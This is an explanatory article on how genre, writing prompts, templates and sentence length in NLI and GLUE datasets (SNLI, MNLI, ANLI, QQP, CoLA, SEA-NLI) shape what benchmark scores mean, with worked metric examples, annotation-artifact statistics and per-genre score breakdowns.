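# How genre, templates and sentence length in benchmark datasets affect what natural-language-inference scores mean

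## The datasets and what their scores are meant to show

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives the pair one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must then be false, and neutral if the premise does not settle the matter. Researchers have tested computers on this task for more than two decades, and some of its datasets have become standard tests for language models. People often take a high score on them as a sign that a model understands language.

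For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their writers instructions that included a worked example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs might be puppies and there might be a stick. |
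| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The same dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

The contradiction depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with one report that a boat sank in the Pacific and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. But if every pair is assumed to describe the same event, even unrelated sentences contradict each other, such as the news of a Supreme Court appointment and a remark about somebody's lunch. Entailment is also looser here than in logic. Annotators may use what they know about the world, and the test is roughly whether an ordinary reader would call the hypothesis definitely true.

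### Three NLI datasets

Bowman and colleagues designed the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs, to avoid doubt about whether the two sentences in a pair describe the same scene. They took captions from Flickr30k, a collection of photo descriptions by earlier crowd workers, and showed them without the photos to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Readers who take both sentences as captions of one photo will assume, without being told, that they describe the same scene. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the development and test items, four more workers each chose a label. A label with at least three of the five votes, counting the original writer's, became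 the official "gold" label. About 2% of these pairs had no majority label, and evaluations leave them out.

In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) kept this procedure but changed the source of the premises. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, or kinds of source. Five genres appear in the training data: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test data: the report of the 9/11 Commission, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press and short pieces on linguistics from the magazine *Verbatim*. A model therefore gets one score on the "matched" set, drawn from the training genres, and another on the "mismatched"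 set, drawn from the other five.

In both corpora, a worker wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. Each premise, whatever its genre or length, therefore occurs once with each label (apart from the few items relabelled in validation), so the premise alone is almost useless for predicting the label. A surface cue is a feature, such as a negation word or sentence length, that predicts the label without the intended judgement. Any such cue must be in the hypothesis or in the relation between the two sentences.

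*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset built by asking crowd workers to fool a model. Each worker saw a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. When the model erred, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the results for the next round. The first two of the three rounds used passages from Wikipedia, and the third added news, fiction, formal speech and how-to articles.

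ANLI's development and test sets contain only verified model errors. The model used in the first round was BERT, a language model from Google, trained on SNLI and MNLI. It scored 86.7% on matched MNLI items but 0% on the first ANLI test set, because the procedure had removed every item it answered correctly. An ANLI score therefore partly reflects how a model differs from the particular older models used to build the dataset.

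### Two datasets that are not NLI

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) comes from the question-and-answer website Quora. Quora wanted a single page for each distinct question and released over 400,000 question pairs, each labeled either duplicate or not duplicate, so that others could work on detecting repeats. For example, "What is the most populous state in the USA?" is a duplicate of a question that asks which American state has the largest number of inhabitants. The relation is symmetric, so a pair has no premise or hypothesis.

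Quora's first sample of question pairs for QQP contained too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, some of them pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. Quora warned users not to take the resulting dataset as representative of what people ask on the site. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019) reports that the training set has 63% non-duplicates and 37% duplicates.

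The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) uses single sentences rather than pairs. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 example sentences from linguistics textbooks, articles and a dissertation. The task is to say whether each sentence is acceptable English. "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is acceptable, but "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" is not. Most of the labels come from the linguists who published the examples. Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences that break only rules taught in school, sentences that are odd only because of facts about the world, and sentences with invented words. Linguists write their examples to isolate one construction, so an unacceptable sentence tends to closely resemble an acceptable one and to fail for a single reason.

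### GLUE and its three metrics

QQP and CoLA are discussed alongside NLI scores because both are part of the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), which Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled from nine existing datasets in *GLUE* (2018). Four of its tasks, including MNLI, are inference tasks. QQP is one of the paraphrase tasks, and CoLA is one of the single-sentence tasks. The format is still spreading. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a Turkish counterpart with its own duplicate-question task.

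GLUE ranks systems by the unweighted average of their scores on nine tasks, but the tasks use different measures. MNLI uses accuracy, QQP uses the mean of accuracy and F1, and CoLA uses the Matthews correlation. These measures can differ widely on the same answers. About 70% of the sentences in CoLA are acceptable, so a program that labeled every sentence acceptable would have an accuracy of about 70% but a Matthews correlation of 0.

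| | Program answers "acceptable" | Program answers "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable sentences (70) | a = 65 | b = 5 |
| Unacceptable sentences (30) | c = 20 | d = 10 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers, (a + d)/100, which is 75%.

F1 measures performance on one class, here the acceptable sentences. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "acceptable" answers that are right (65 of 85), and recall, the share of acceptable sentences that the program finds (65 of 70). This equals 2a/(2a + b + c) = 130/155, or 84 on GLUE's scale of 100. If F1 were calculated for the unacceptable sentences instead, the same answers would score 44.

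The Matthews correlation measures how closely the answers track the labels, from −1 through 0 for uninformed guessing to 1 for a perfect match:

$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{650 - 100}{\sqrt{70 \cdot 30 \cdot 85 \cdot 15}} \approx 0.34$$

So the same set of answers scores 75 on accuracy, 84 on F1 or 34 on Matthews correlation. A program that called every sentence acceptable would still get an accuracy of 70 and an F1 of 82, but a Matthews correlation of 0 by the usual convention. Warstadt and colleagues chose Matthews correlation because accuracy and F1 favour a program that leans towards the more common class. If the program that gave the original answers learned to reject five more of the unacceptable sentences, its accuracy would rise by 5 points, its F1 by about 3 and its Matthews correlation by about 15. GLUE averages scores on these measures as if their points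 were equivalent.

The published scores show the same thing. The word-averaging row below is a baseline from Wang and colleagues that represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors and so ignores word order. The other two rows come from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), in which crowd workers took the GLUE tests after a short training.

| | CoLA (Matthews) | QQP (accuracy / F1) | MNLI (matched / mismatched accuracy) |
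|---|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 0.0 | 79.1 / 51.4 | 56.0 / 56.4 |
| BERT | 60.5 | 89.3 / 72.1 | 86.7 / 85.9 |
| Crowd workers | 66.4 | 80.4 / 59.5 | 92.0 / 92.8 |

When Warstadt and colleagues gave CoLA sentences to five doctoral students in linguistics, the students agreed with the labels 86.1% of the time on average, but the Matthews correlation was only 0.697. The bottom row therefore doesn't show that people are much worse at grammar than at inference. For the same reason, one system's CoLA score can't be compared directly with its MNLI score, though two systems' scores on the same task can be.

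### What "prompt" and "template" refer to

Writers on benchmarks use "prompt" and "template" for three different things, and studies of each can look as if they were about the others.

The writing prompt is the set of instructions and examples given to the person or model that writes the hypotheses. Williams and colleagues used five for MNLI: one each for written non-fiction, speech, fiction, letters, and the 9/11 report, which had its own prompt because of its painful content. A writing prompt is used only when the dataset is created, but any habits it encourages remain in the items used to test every later model.

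An item template is a fixed sentence pattern with slots. A short script can generate thousands of neutral pairs from the premise "The [person] thanked the [other person]" and the hypothesis "The [other person] thanked the [person]" by filling in doctors, lawyers and so on. None of the five datasets consists of items like these. Their sentences can still be formulaic, since a worker who has to write hundreds of false captions may well settle on a few reliable methods. SNLI's help page for workers included a warning against reusing one sentence for many captions.

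An evaluation prompt is the wording and layout a tester uses to present an item to a language model, for instance "Does the first sentence imply the second? Answer yes, no or maybe." BERT needed no prompt because researchers trained it on labelled pairs to output labels directly. Prompts became an issue when testers began giving old NLI items to general-purpose chat models, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) did with SNLI and MNLI. A tester can change the prompt without changing the dataset.

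### From a high score to understanding

In 2003, before any of these datasets existed, Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues proposed detecting entailment and contradiction as a "minimal metric" for systems that are supposed to understand text, in *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*. Williams and colleagues gave a fuller argument for using NLI to test understanding, which is that translation and dialogue also involve other hard problems, such as producing fluent output, whereas the only hard part of NLI should be working out what the sentences mean, including their quantifiers, tenses, pronouns and ambiguities.

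Set out in steps, the argument from a score to understanding runs as follows (with "assumption" for what logicians would call a premise, to keep that word for the first sentence of an NLI pair):

1. The system scores high on the benchmark.
2. Assumption of coverage: the items represent the task.
3. Assumption of no other route: only understanding yields the right answers.
4. Therefore the system understands the language that the task calls for.

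Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask for much the same two things. They distinguish a task, which is a skill, from a benchmark, which is one concrete dataset and metric for that skill. They argue that a valid benchmark should reflect the full range of language in its domain, and that a system should be able to come near human scores only by using the skill itself. Psychologists call the general property construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence for a claim about what the test is supposed to measure.

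Genre mainly affects coverage. The image captions in SNLI describe what is visible at one moment, and Williams and colleagues point out that words for time, belief and possibility ("yesterday", "know", "should") are so rare in the dataset that they hardly affect the score. A model could handle all of them badly and still score well. MNLI's ten genres reduce this problem, but it is hard to say what would solve it, because premises and hypotheses don't naturally occur in pairs. Wang and colleagues accordingly call NLI a task with "no natural input distribution". Since there is no population of pairs from which to draw a fair sample, any claim that a dataset represents the task depends on somebody's choice of texts.

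Templates can also limit coverage. A thousand pairs from the thanking pattern above are closer to one question than to a thousand, because a system that handles the pattern correctly will get nearly all of them right. If the pattern appears with only one label in the training data, a model can also learn to predict the label from the pattern and ignore the words in the slots.

Sentence length mainly threatens the assumption that a model has no other route to the right label. In the dog example, the entailed hypothesis has four words, the contradiction seven and the neutral one eight. This is hardly an accident, because an easy way to write something true is to leave details out, and an easy way to write something that might be true is to add one. If enough workers wrote this way, a program could beat chance by counting words. Length also affects coverage, because a model that handles short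 captions may fail to follow a long sentence from a government report.

In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) predicted QQP's labels without reading the questions. They used only how often each question occurs in the dataset and how many other questions are paired with both, and were right 79.6% of the time, where chance was 50%. Their likely explanation is that the non-duplicate pairs added to the dataset brought in questions that occur only once or twice. On MNLI, the same method did worse than always guessing the most common label.

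BERT beat the crowd workers on QQP by more than 12 points of F1, but it seems unlikely that it understood the questions better than they did. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched Quora's labels. BERT could learn the labellers' habits from 364,000 labelled examples, while the workers had only twenty.

ANLI is meant to keep out cues that models already exploit. Workers wrote its items to fool a model, and a cue that the model already used would not help them do that. Nie and colleagues report that models which saw only the hypothesis did poorly on its test sets. Bowman and Dahl accept that this kind of collection can remove items with trivial cues, but object that it damages coverage by excluding the parts of language that the opposing model has mastered, which a test of the whole task ought to include. They also object that it rewards a new model for making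 different mistakes from the old one, because the items that would expose the new mistakes are ones the old model got right, and these never entered the test. These objections seem right for a ranking of models by ANLI score alone, but they have less force when researchers use ANLI alongside an ordinary test set to find weaknesses.

Developers of newer benchmarks often leave both assumptions unexamined. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on established language tests had trouble with tasks in invented languages. It suggests that the more likely explanation is that some of the established tests never required the ability they are named after.

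Even if both assumptions hold, the conclusion is only about the task, and "understands language" is a much broader claim. Condoravdi and colleagues' word "minimal" fits because a system that cannot detect a contradiction has not understood the text, but one that can may still fail at much else. Evidence for the broader claim would have to come from the pattern of scores across many tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual requirement that scores on tests of one ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on unrelated tests. If MNLI scores correlated as strongly with trivia scores as with scores on other inference tests, they would be poor evidence for any ability specific to inference.

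## Counting genre, length and wording in each dataset

Researchers can measure a dataset's text, without running a model, to check part of the argument that a high score shows understanding. Counts of genre and vocabulary show how much of the language the items cover. Counts of wording features by label show whether any of them gives away the answer. A set of these measurements, called a dataset profile, helps readers interpret scores on the dataset.

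Profiling began partly as a way of working out who wrote a text. Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, define it as turning a text $t$ into a list of numbers,

$$\phi(t) = \langle f_1(t), f_2(t), \dots, f_n(t) \rangle$$

where each $f_i$ measures one property, such as words per sentence or the share of words that are verbs. The software they use measures 124 properties by fixed rules, so anyone who runs it on the same text should get the same numbers. An NLI profile needs some further measures, because its items have two sentences and a label.

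| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Genre shares | Divide the number of items from each kind of source by the total. |
| Sentence length | Count words, characters or tokens, separately for premises and hypotheses. |
| Word overlap | Compare the set of words in the hypothesis with the set in the premise. |
| Full sentences | Run a parser and count the texts that it analyses as complete sentences. |
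| Stock phrases | Count the most common opening words or short word sequences. |
| Feature–label association | Compare a label's frequency among items with the feature and among all items. |

Some of these measures depend on choices, such as whether to count sentence length in words or tokens. BERT and similar models split text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of rare words or punctuation marks, so a sentence usually has more tokens than words.

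Word overlap has at least two common definitions. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the neutral hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" share three of twelve words, a similarity of 0.25. The entailed hypothesis, "There are animals outdoors", shares only "are" with the premise, a similarity of 0.1. Containment is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. If a worker builds a hypothesis from five words of a twenty-word premise, containment is 1 but Jaccard similarity is only 0.25. Jaccard similarity therefore tends to be lower in genres with long premises, even if workers copy just as much.

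### Genre and sentence length in MNLI

Williams and colleagues kept MNLI's genres almost equal in size. Four of the five training genres have about 77,300 pairs each, or 19.7% of the training data, and the fifth, telephone conversations, has 83,348, or 21.2%. Each of the ten genres has 2,000 development pairs and 2,000 test pairs. By their counts, the premises vary much more in length and form. "Full sentences" here means premises that the Stanford Parser, a grammatical analysis program, treated as complete sentences.

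| Genre | In training data? | Mean premise length (words) | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Yes | 14.4 | 94% |
| Government | Yes | 24.4 | 90% |
| *Slate* | Yes | 21.4 | 94% |
| Telephone | Yes | 25.9 | 71% |
| Travel guides | Yes | 24.9 | 97% |
| 9/11 report | No | 20.6 | 98% |
| Face-to-face talk | No | 18.1 | 91% |
| Fundraising letters | No | 20.0 | 95% |
| Oxford University Press | No | 25.7 | 96% |
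| *Verbatim* | No | 28.3 | 93% |
| All of MNLI | | 22.3 | 91% |
| SNLI (captions) | | 14.1 | 74% |

The five training genres average 22.2 words per premise and the other five average 22.5, so premise length is unlikely to explain a gap between a model's matched and mismatched scores. Fiction premises are about as short as SNLI's captions, so if a model does worse on fiction than on captions, premise length is unlikely to be the reason.

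Telephone talk has far fewer full sentences than face-to-face talk. Williams and colleagues suggest this is because people on the phone can't see each other and so interrupt each other more. The transcripts may also contribute. In the samples they print, the face-to-face premise has capitals and full stops but the telephone premise has neither, which could affect the parser.

Hypotheses vary much less than premises. In every MNLI genre, 96% to 99% of them are full sentences. *VAULT* (2025) puts their average length at about 10 words, less than half that of the premises. The smaller variation makes sense because crowd workers wrote all the hypotheses, while the premises come from ten kinds of source. For the same reason, adding genres does little by itself to remove surface cues from the hypotheses.

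Williams and colleagues also counted how many development pairs contain certain kinds of word. They used automatic part-of-speech tags to identify negation, modal verbs ("should", "might") and comparatives, and word lists to identify the other kinds.

| Feature | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 5% | 31% |
| Modal verbs | under 1% | 28% |
| Belief verbs ("know", "think") | under 1% | 19% |
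| Quantifiers ("all", "few") | 33% | 63% |
| Time words | 19% | 36% |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 3% | 17% |
| Conditionals ("if") | 4% | 15% |

Some of the increase comes from length alone, because a longer text has more chances to contain any given word. MNLI's premises are about 1.6 times as long as SNLI's, which could account for much of the rise in quantifiers and time words. The extra length can't account for a sixfold rise in negation, or for modal and belief verbs that are almost absent from SNLI, so most of the increase in those words must come from the change of genre.

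### CoLA, QQP and ANLI

CoLA's counterpart to genre is the publication that a sentence comes from. Warstadt and colleagues list 23 sources, including six syntax textbooks that supply half of the sentences. The rest come from more specialised works, such as a reference book on verbs and a dissertation on where question words can move. Of all the sentences, 70.5% are acceptable, but the share ranges from 57.1% in an article on relative clauses to 84.5% in one of the textbooks. A model that could recognise a source by its style would therefore gain a little information about the label. Six of the sources appear only in the development and test data, so researchers can check whether a model relies on recognising sources.

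Warstadt and colleagues also tagged the development set for grammatical constructions. More than 40% of its sentences involve a verb with an unusual arrangement of subject and objects, as in the passive, partly because several of the sources are about this topic. Most other constructions appear in 10–20% of sentences. It is hard to say whether this balance is fair, since linguists have no agreed list of constructions that a grammar test should cover.

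CoLA's editors changed some of its wording. They replaced words outside the 100,000 most frequent in a large corpus of British English, and they completed fragments, so that "The Bill's book" became "The Bill's book has a red cover". A count of full sentences would therefore mostly measure the editing. Where a linguist had marked an optional word, the editors made two items, such as the acceptable "Betsy buttered the toast" and the unacceptable "Betsy buttered at the toast". Counting words is of little use for pairs that differ only in "at".

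CoLA's sentences are short. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 11 BERT tokens in the development set, with a range of 5 to 35. The paper's average for matched MNLI items is 39, but each item contains two sentences. The token counts include punctuation and may include the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of its input, so the average CoLA sentence probably has eight to ten words.

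The published counts are less complete for QQP, where 63% of the pairs are non-duplicates. *Identifying Semantically Duplicate Questions Using Data Science Approach* (2020) gives an average of 59.5 characters for the first question in a pair and 60.1 for the second. *VAULT*'s figures for MNLI and ANLI imply nearly six characters per word, and at the same ratio Quora questions would average ten or eleven words. The longest question has 1,169 characters, while a few dozen entries have five or fewer and are hardly questions.

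*Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* reports that the pairs contain 537,933 different questions, of which 111,780 (21%) occur in more than one pair. It also states that 79.22% of questions appear more than once, but by its own counts this is the share that appear only once.

No one seems to have published a count of QQP's stock question openings. *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021) shows how to make one by tabulating the first word of every question in datasets that test reading. A count would be useful because, if stock openings are common, they make word overlap a worse guide to whether two questions are duplicates. Two questions that begin with "What is the best way to", for example, share six words even if their subjects are unrelated.

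Negation is rare in QQP. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) trained a program to detect negation, including prefixes as in "impossible", and found it in 8.1% of QQP's sentences, compared with 15.8–20.2% of questions in general English. They then read 1,000 of the validation pairs with negation and judged that removing it would not change the correct label for 97.4% of them. A system could therefore ignore almost all negation in QQP and lose very little accuracy. In one of the exceptions, "not-so-boring baby shower games" matches "baby shower games that are actually fun".

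*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) similarly summarises earlier counts for NLI datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, as showing that negations are few and often make no difference to the label. The 31% for MNLI need not conflict with this. It is above the 22.6–29.9% that Hossain and colleagues give for sentences of general English, but it is for pairs, and a pair has two sentences in which a negation can occur.

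According to *VAULT*, ANLI's hypotheses average about 11 words, hardly more than MNLI's, so their length is unlikely to be the main reason ANLI is much harder for models. The datasets' most frequent words differ more. SNLI's include "man", "woman" and "people", while ANLI's include "film", "first" and "scene", which fits ANLI's heavy use of Wikipedia.

### Words that go with a label

The counts so far mostly concern coverage. To find surface cues, researchers have to bring in the labels. A standard measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a feature $f$ and a label $l$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

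$$\text{PMI}(f, l) = \ln \frac{p(f, l)}{p(f)\,p(l)} = \ln \frac{p(l \mid f)}{p(l)}$$

Here $p(l \mid f)$ is the share of items with the feature that have the label, and $p(l)$ is the label's share of all items. PMI is positive if the label is more common among items with the feature than among all items, negative if it is less common, and 0 if it is equally common.

Negation in MNLI is a good case to work through. About 6,200 of the 20,000 development pairs contain it. If negation had nothing to do with the label, a third of these, or about 2,070, would be contradictions. The actual share is 48%, or about 2,980 pairs, so

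$$\text{PMI}(\text{negation}, \text{contradiction}) = \ln \frac{0.48}{0.333} = \ln 1.44 \approx 0.36$$

Suppose a program answers "contradiction" whenever it finds a negation and "neutral" otherwise. If the other two labels are equally common among the remaining pairs, it will be right about 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Williams and colleagues appear to count a pair if either sentence contains a negation. If so, the cue would be stronger than 0.36 if only negations in the hypothesis were counted, because each premise occurs with all three labels and a negation in the premise therefore doesn't help predict the label.

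PMI is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, gets the highest possible value, ln 3 or about 1.10, though this could easily be chance. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by adding 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The rare word's counts for the three labels change from 0, 0 and 5 to 100, 100 and 105, and its PMI falls to about 0.03. The PMI of a word with counts of 300, 300 and 2,400 only falls from 0.88 to 0.82. The words that still rank highest are both frequent and closely tied to one label.

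| Label | Telltale words in SNLI | Telltale words in MNLI | Likely habit of the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, outside, animal, instrument, least | some, something, sometimes, various | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many | Add a detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | never, no, nothing | Deny the premise, or name something incompatible with it |

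Some of these words have nothing to do with logic. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" is probably there because so many of the photos are of dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds similar cues in two-word phrases. "An animal" and "is outside" point to entailment, and every hypothesis with "nobody is" is a contradiction, though that doesn't show how common the phrase is. Gururangan and colleagues note that even their most telling words are not very frequent, and infer from this that workers had many different habits.

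Gururangan and colleagues trace some of the words to SNLI's writing prompt, whose examples the workers seem to have imitated. The entailed hypothesis in the prompt's dog example, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words most closely tied to entailment. It also drops the number "two", and many of the workers' entailed hypotheses drop numbers as well. The neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses are characteristic of neutral hypotheses in SNLI.

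This explanation is plausible, but counts can't confirm it. Many of the captions describe dogs and outdoor scenes, and "animal" and "outdoors" are the obvious general words for these, whatever example a worker has read. MNLI's writing prompts had other examples, and the words that predict its labels are different, as one would expect if examples matter, but its premises are different too. To separate the two causes, someone would have to give two groups of workers the same captions with different examples.

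### Lengths that go with a label

In the same paper, Gururangan and colleagues found that hypothesis length differs by label in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. An increase from a base rate of a third to a half corresponds to a PMI of about 0.41, so a very short or very long hypothesis in SNLI is at least as informative about the label as a negation in MNLI. They report that length is also a cue in MNLI, but a weaker one, possibly because of its mix of genres.

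Short entailments suggest that workers often wrote them by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A program that labelled every such hypothesis an entailment would be right about 96% of the time, but these hypotheses appear in only about 3% of pairs, so the cue adds little to a score. Using a different check for copying, Williams and colleagues found that 2.5% of SNLI's hypotheses, but only 0.9% of MNLI's, were the premise with something deleted. Overall word overlap is nearly the same in the two datasets, with 29% of pairs in SNLI and 30% in MNLI having an overlap above 37%.

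The direction of a length cue can vary, even within one dataset. In MNLI, 42% of the items that Williams and colleagues tag as longer than 20 words are entailments. The tag presumably refers to hypotheses, since it applies to only 5% of the pairs and the average premise has 22 words. In these entailments, workers may have rephrased a whole long premise. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) reports that in CMNLI, a Chinese dataset based on MNLI, neutral hypotheses are the longest on average, with a mean of 18.35 tokens. Neutral hypotheses may therefore be longer on average even though most of the very longest hypotheses have other labels. Comparing averages would miss this, so a profile is better if it gives the whole distribution of lengths for each label.

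### Length and overlap checks in SEA-NLI

Developers of newer datasets often try to keep these cues out. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 2,160 items about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries. A language model, GPT-5.2, wrote the sentences, and native speakers checked them. In a pilot, the researchers found that words such as "might" and "perhaps" were associated with the neutral label, so they banned these words from neutral hypotheses. In the final writing prompt, they also told the model not to make contradictions simply by adding "not" and to avoid high word overlap in entailments. The three hypotheses for a premise could differ in length by at most four words, a loose limit that SNLI's dog example, with hypotheses of four, seven and eight words, would satisfy.

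The researchers then discarded any item that either of two programs labelled correctly. One of the programs used only word counts. GPT-5.2 rewrote the discarded items, and the researchers filtered the new versions in the same way, for four rounds in all. Items that passed at the first attempt form the "normal" set, and rewritten items that passed form the "hard" set.

To check what cues remained, Chomphooyod and colleagues tried two rules that ignore meaning. The first labels pairs by the Jaccard similarity between premise and hypothesis, with high overlap labeled entailment, medium overlap contradiction and low overlap neutral. The second labels the longest hypotheses entailment, medium-length ones contradiction and the shortest neutral. The figures below are F1 scores averaged over the three labels, weighted by how common each label is. Random guessing would score about 33 if the labels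 were equally common.

| Rule | Before filtering | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 57.0 | 54.1 | 39.7 |
| Hypothesis length | 51.0 | 39.0 | 54.0 |

After filtering, the normal set still has a clear overlap cue, and the hard set has a stronger length cue than the unfiltered data. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the stronger length cue to the hard set's labels, which lean towards entailment. They may be right, and comparing the length rule with a program that always answers "entailment" would test this. Rewriting is another possible cause, since the items accepted in later rounds were longer on average. The researchers correctly conclude that length alone is not enough to predict the label, but this is a weak claim. They also state that they found no patterns that a model could use as a shortcut, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 54 for a rule that uses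 only length.

SEA-NLI also reverses SNLI's length cue. Its entailed hypotheses tend to be the longest and its neutral ones the shortest. A model that learned from SNLI to associate short hypotheses with entailment would lose points on SEA-NLI by relying on length.

### From an available cue to a shortcut

Counting can show that a cue is available, but not whether a model uses it. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) profiled 17 datasets for detecting arguments in text. Sentences with arguments averaged 24 words and those without averaged 20. The two groups were similar in structure but differed a good deal in vocabulary. The researchers concluded only that models could use subject matter as a shortcut, and ran separate experiments to test whether they did.

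Counts can also be a poor guide to how much a weakness matters. Hossain and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on items with negation. In QQP, where 97.4% of the negations made no difference to the label, its F1 was 21% lower on the pairs where negation did matter. In CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, only 45.1% of the negations made no difference, but the drop was similar, at 24%. From the counts alone, one would probably have expected RoBERTa to handle negation much worse after training on QQP than after training on CommonsenseQA. The QQP figure is rough, though, because it comes from only about 26 pairs.

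Williams and colleagues found that their three baseline models were two or three points more accurate on MNLI pairs with negation than on the whole development set. They suggested that the models might be using negation to predict contradiction, but the same gap would appear if contradictions containing "not" or "never" were easier to understand.

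## Scores broken down by genre, length and source

A simple score breakdown compares a model's accuracy on pairs with negation to its accuracy on all pairs. Researchers can do the same for any feature they have recorded, such as the premise's genre, length or source publication. A breakdown shows where a model does badly, which a single average hides. It is much weaker evidence about why, because pairs from one genre usually share other features too.

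### How the mix of genres moves an average

Williams and colleagues tested ESIM, one of the strongest NLI models of 2017, on each of MNLI's genres. It was right on 74.8% of the government items and 67.9% of the *Slate* items. A model's overall accuracy $A$ is the average of its accuracies $a_g$ in each genre, weighted by each genre's share $w_g$ of the items:

$$A = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

On a test set with 90% government text and 10% *Slate* articles, ESIM would score 0.9 × 74.8 + 0.1 × 67.9 = 74.1%. With the shares reversed, it would score 68.6%. The 5.5-point difference comes entirely from the choice of texts.

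This can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model is one point better than ESIM in both genres, scoring 75.8% on government text and 68.9% on *Slate*. On the test set that is mostly *Slate*, it would score 69.6%, which is 4.5 points lower than ESIM's score on the test set that is mostly government text.

The remedy is to reweight by measuring accuracy in each genre separately and combining the results with the same weights for every model. With equal weights, ESIM gets 71.35% and the second model 72.35%, regardless of the mix of genres each was tested on. MNLI's overall score already weights genres equally because each genre has 2,000 test items. The choice of weights is still a judgment, since sentence pairs have no natural distribution to match. For someone who wants a model to check government reports, the government score is more relevant than the average.

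Reweighting doesn't help if a genre has too few items to measure. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ items, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 2,000 items per genre, the margin of error is 1.9 points either way for ESIM's government score and 2.0 for its *Slate* score. The margin for the difference between them is 2.8 points, so the 6.9-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a test set of 2,000 items that is 90% *Slate* has only 200 government items, which gives the government score a margin of 6 points. Weighting the two genres equally in that test set would increase the margin of the overall score from 2.0 to 3.2 points.

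The table below gives the scores of three models by genre. CBOW adds up the vectors of a sentence's words and ignores their order. The BiLSTM reads each sentence in both directions and compresses it into one vector, while ESIM also compares the words of the two sentences directly. The BiLSTM figures come from *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017), and that model was trained on SNLI as well as MNLI. "Agreement" is how often an individual annotator's label matched the gold label.

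| Genre | ESIM | BiLSTM | CBOW | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 73.0 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 89.4 |
| Government | 74.8 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 87.4 |
| *Slate* | 67.9 | 68.4 | 60.6 | 87.1 |
| Telephone | 72.2 | 67.7 | 63.7 | 88.3 |
| Travel guides | 73.7 | 66.8 | 64.6 | 89.9 |
| 9/11 report | 71.9 | 68.5 | 63.2 | 90.1 |
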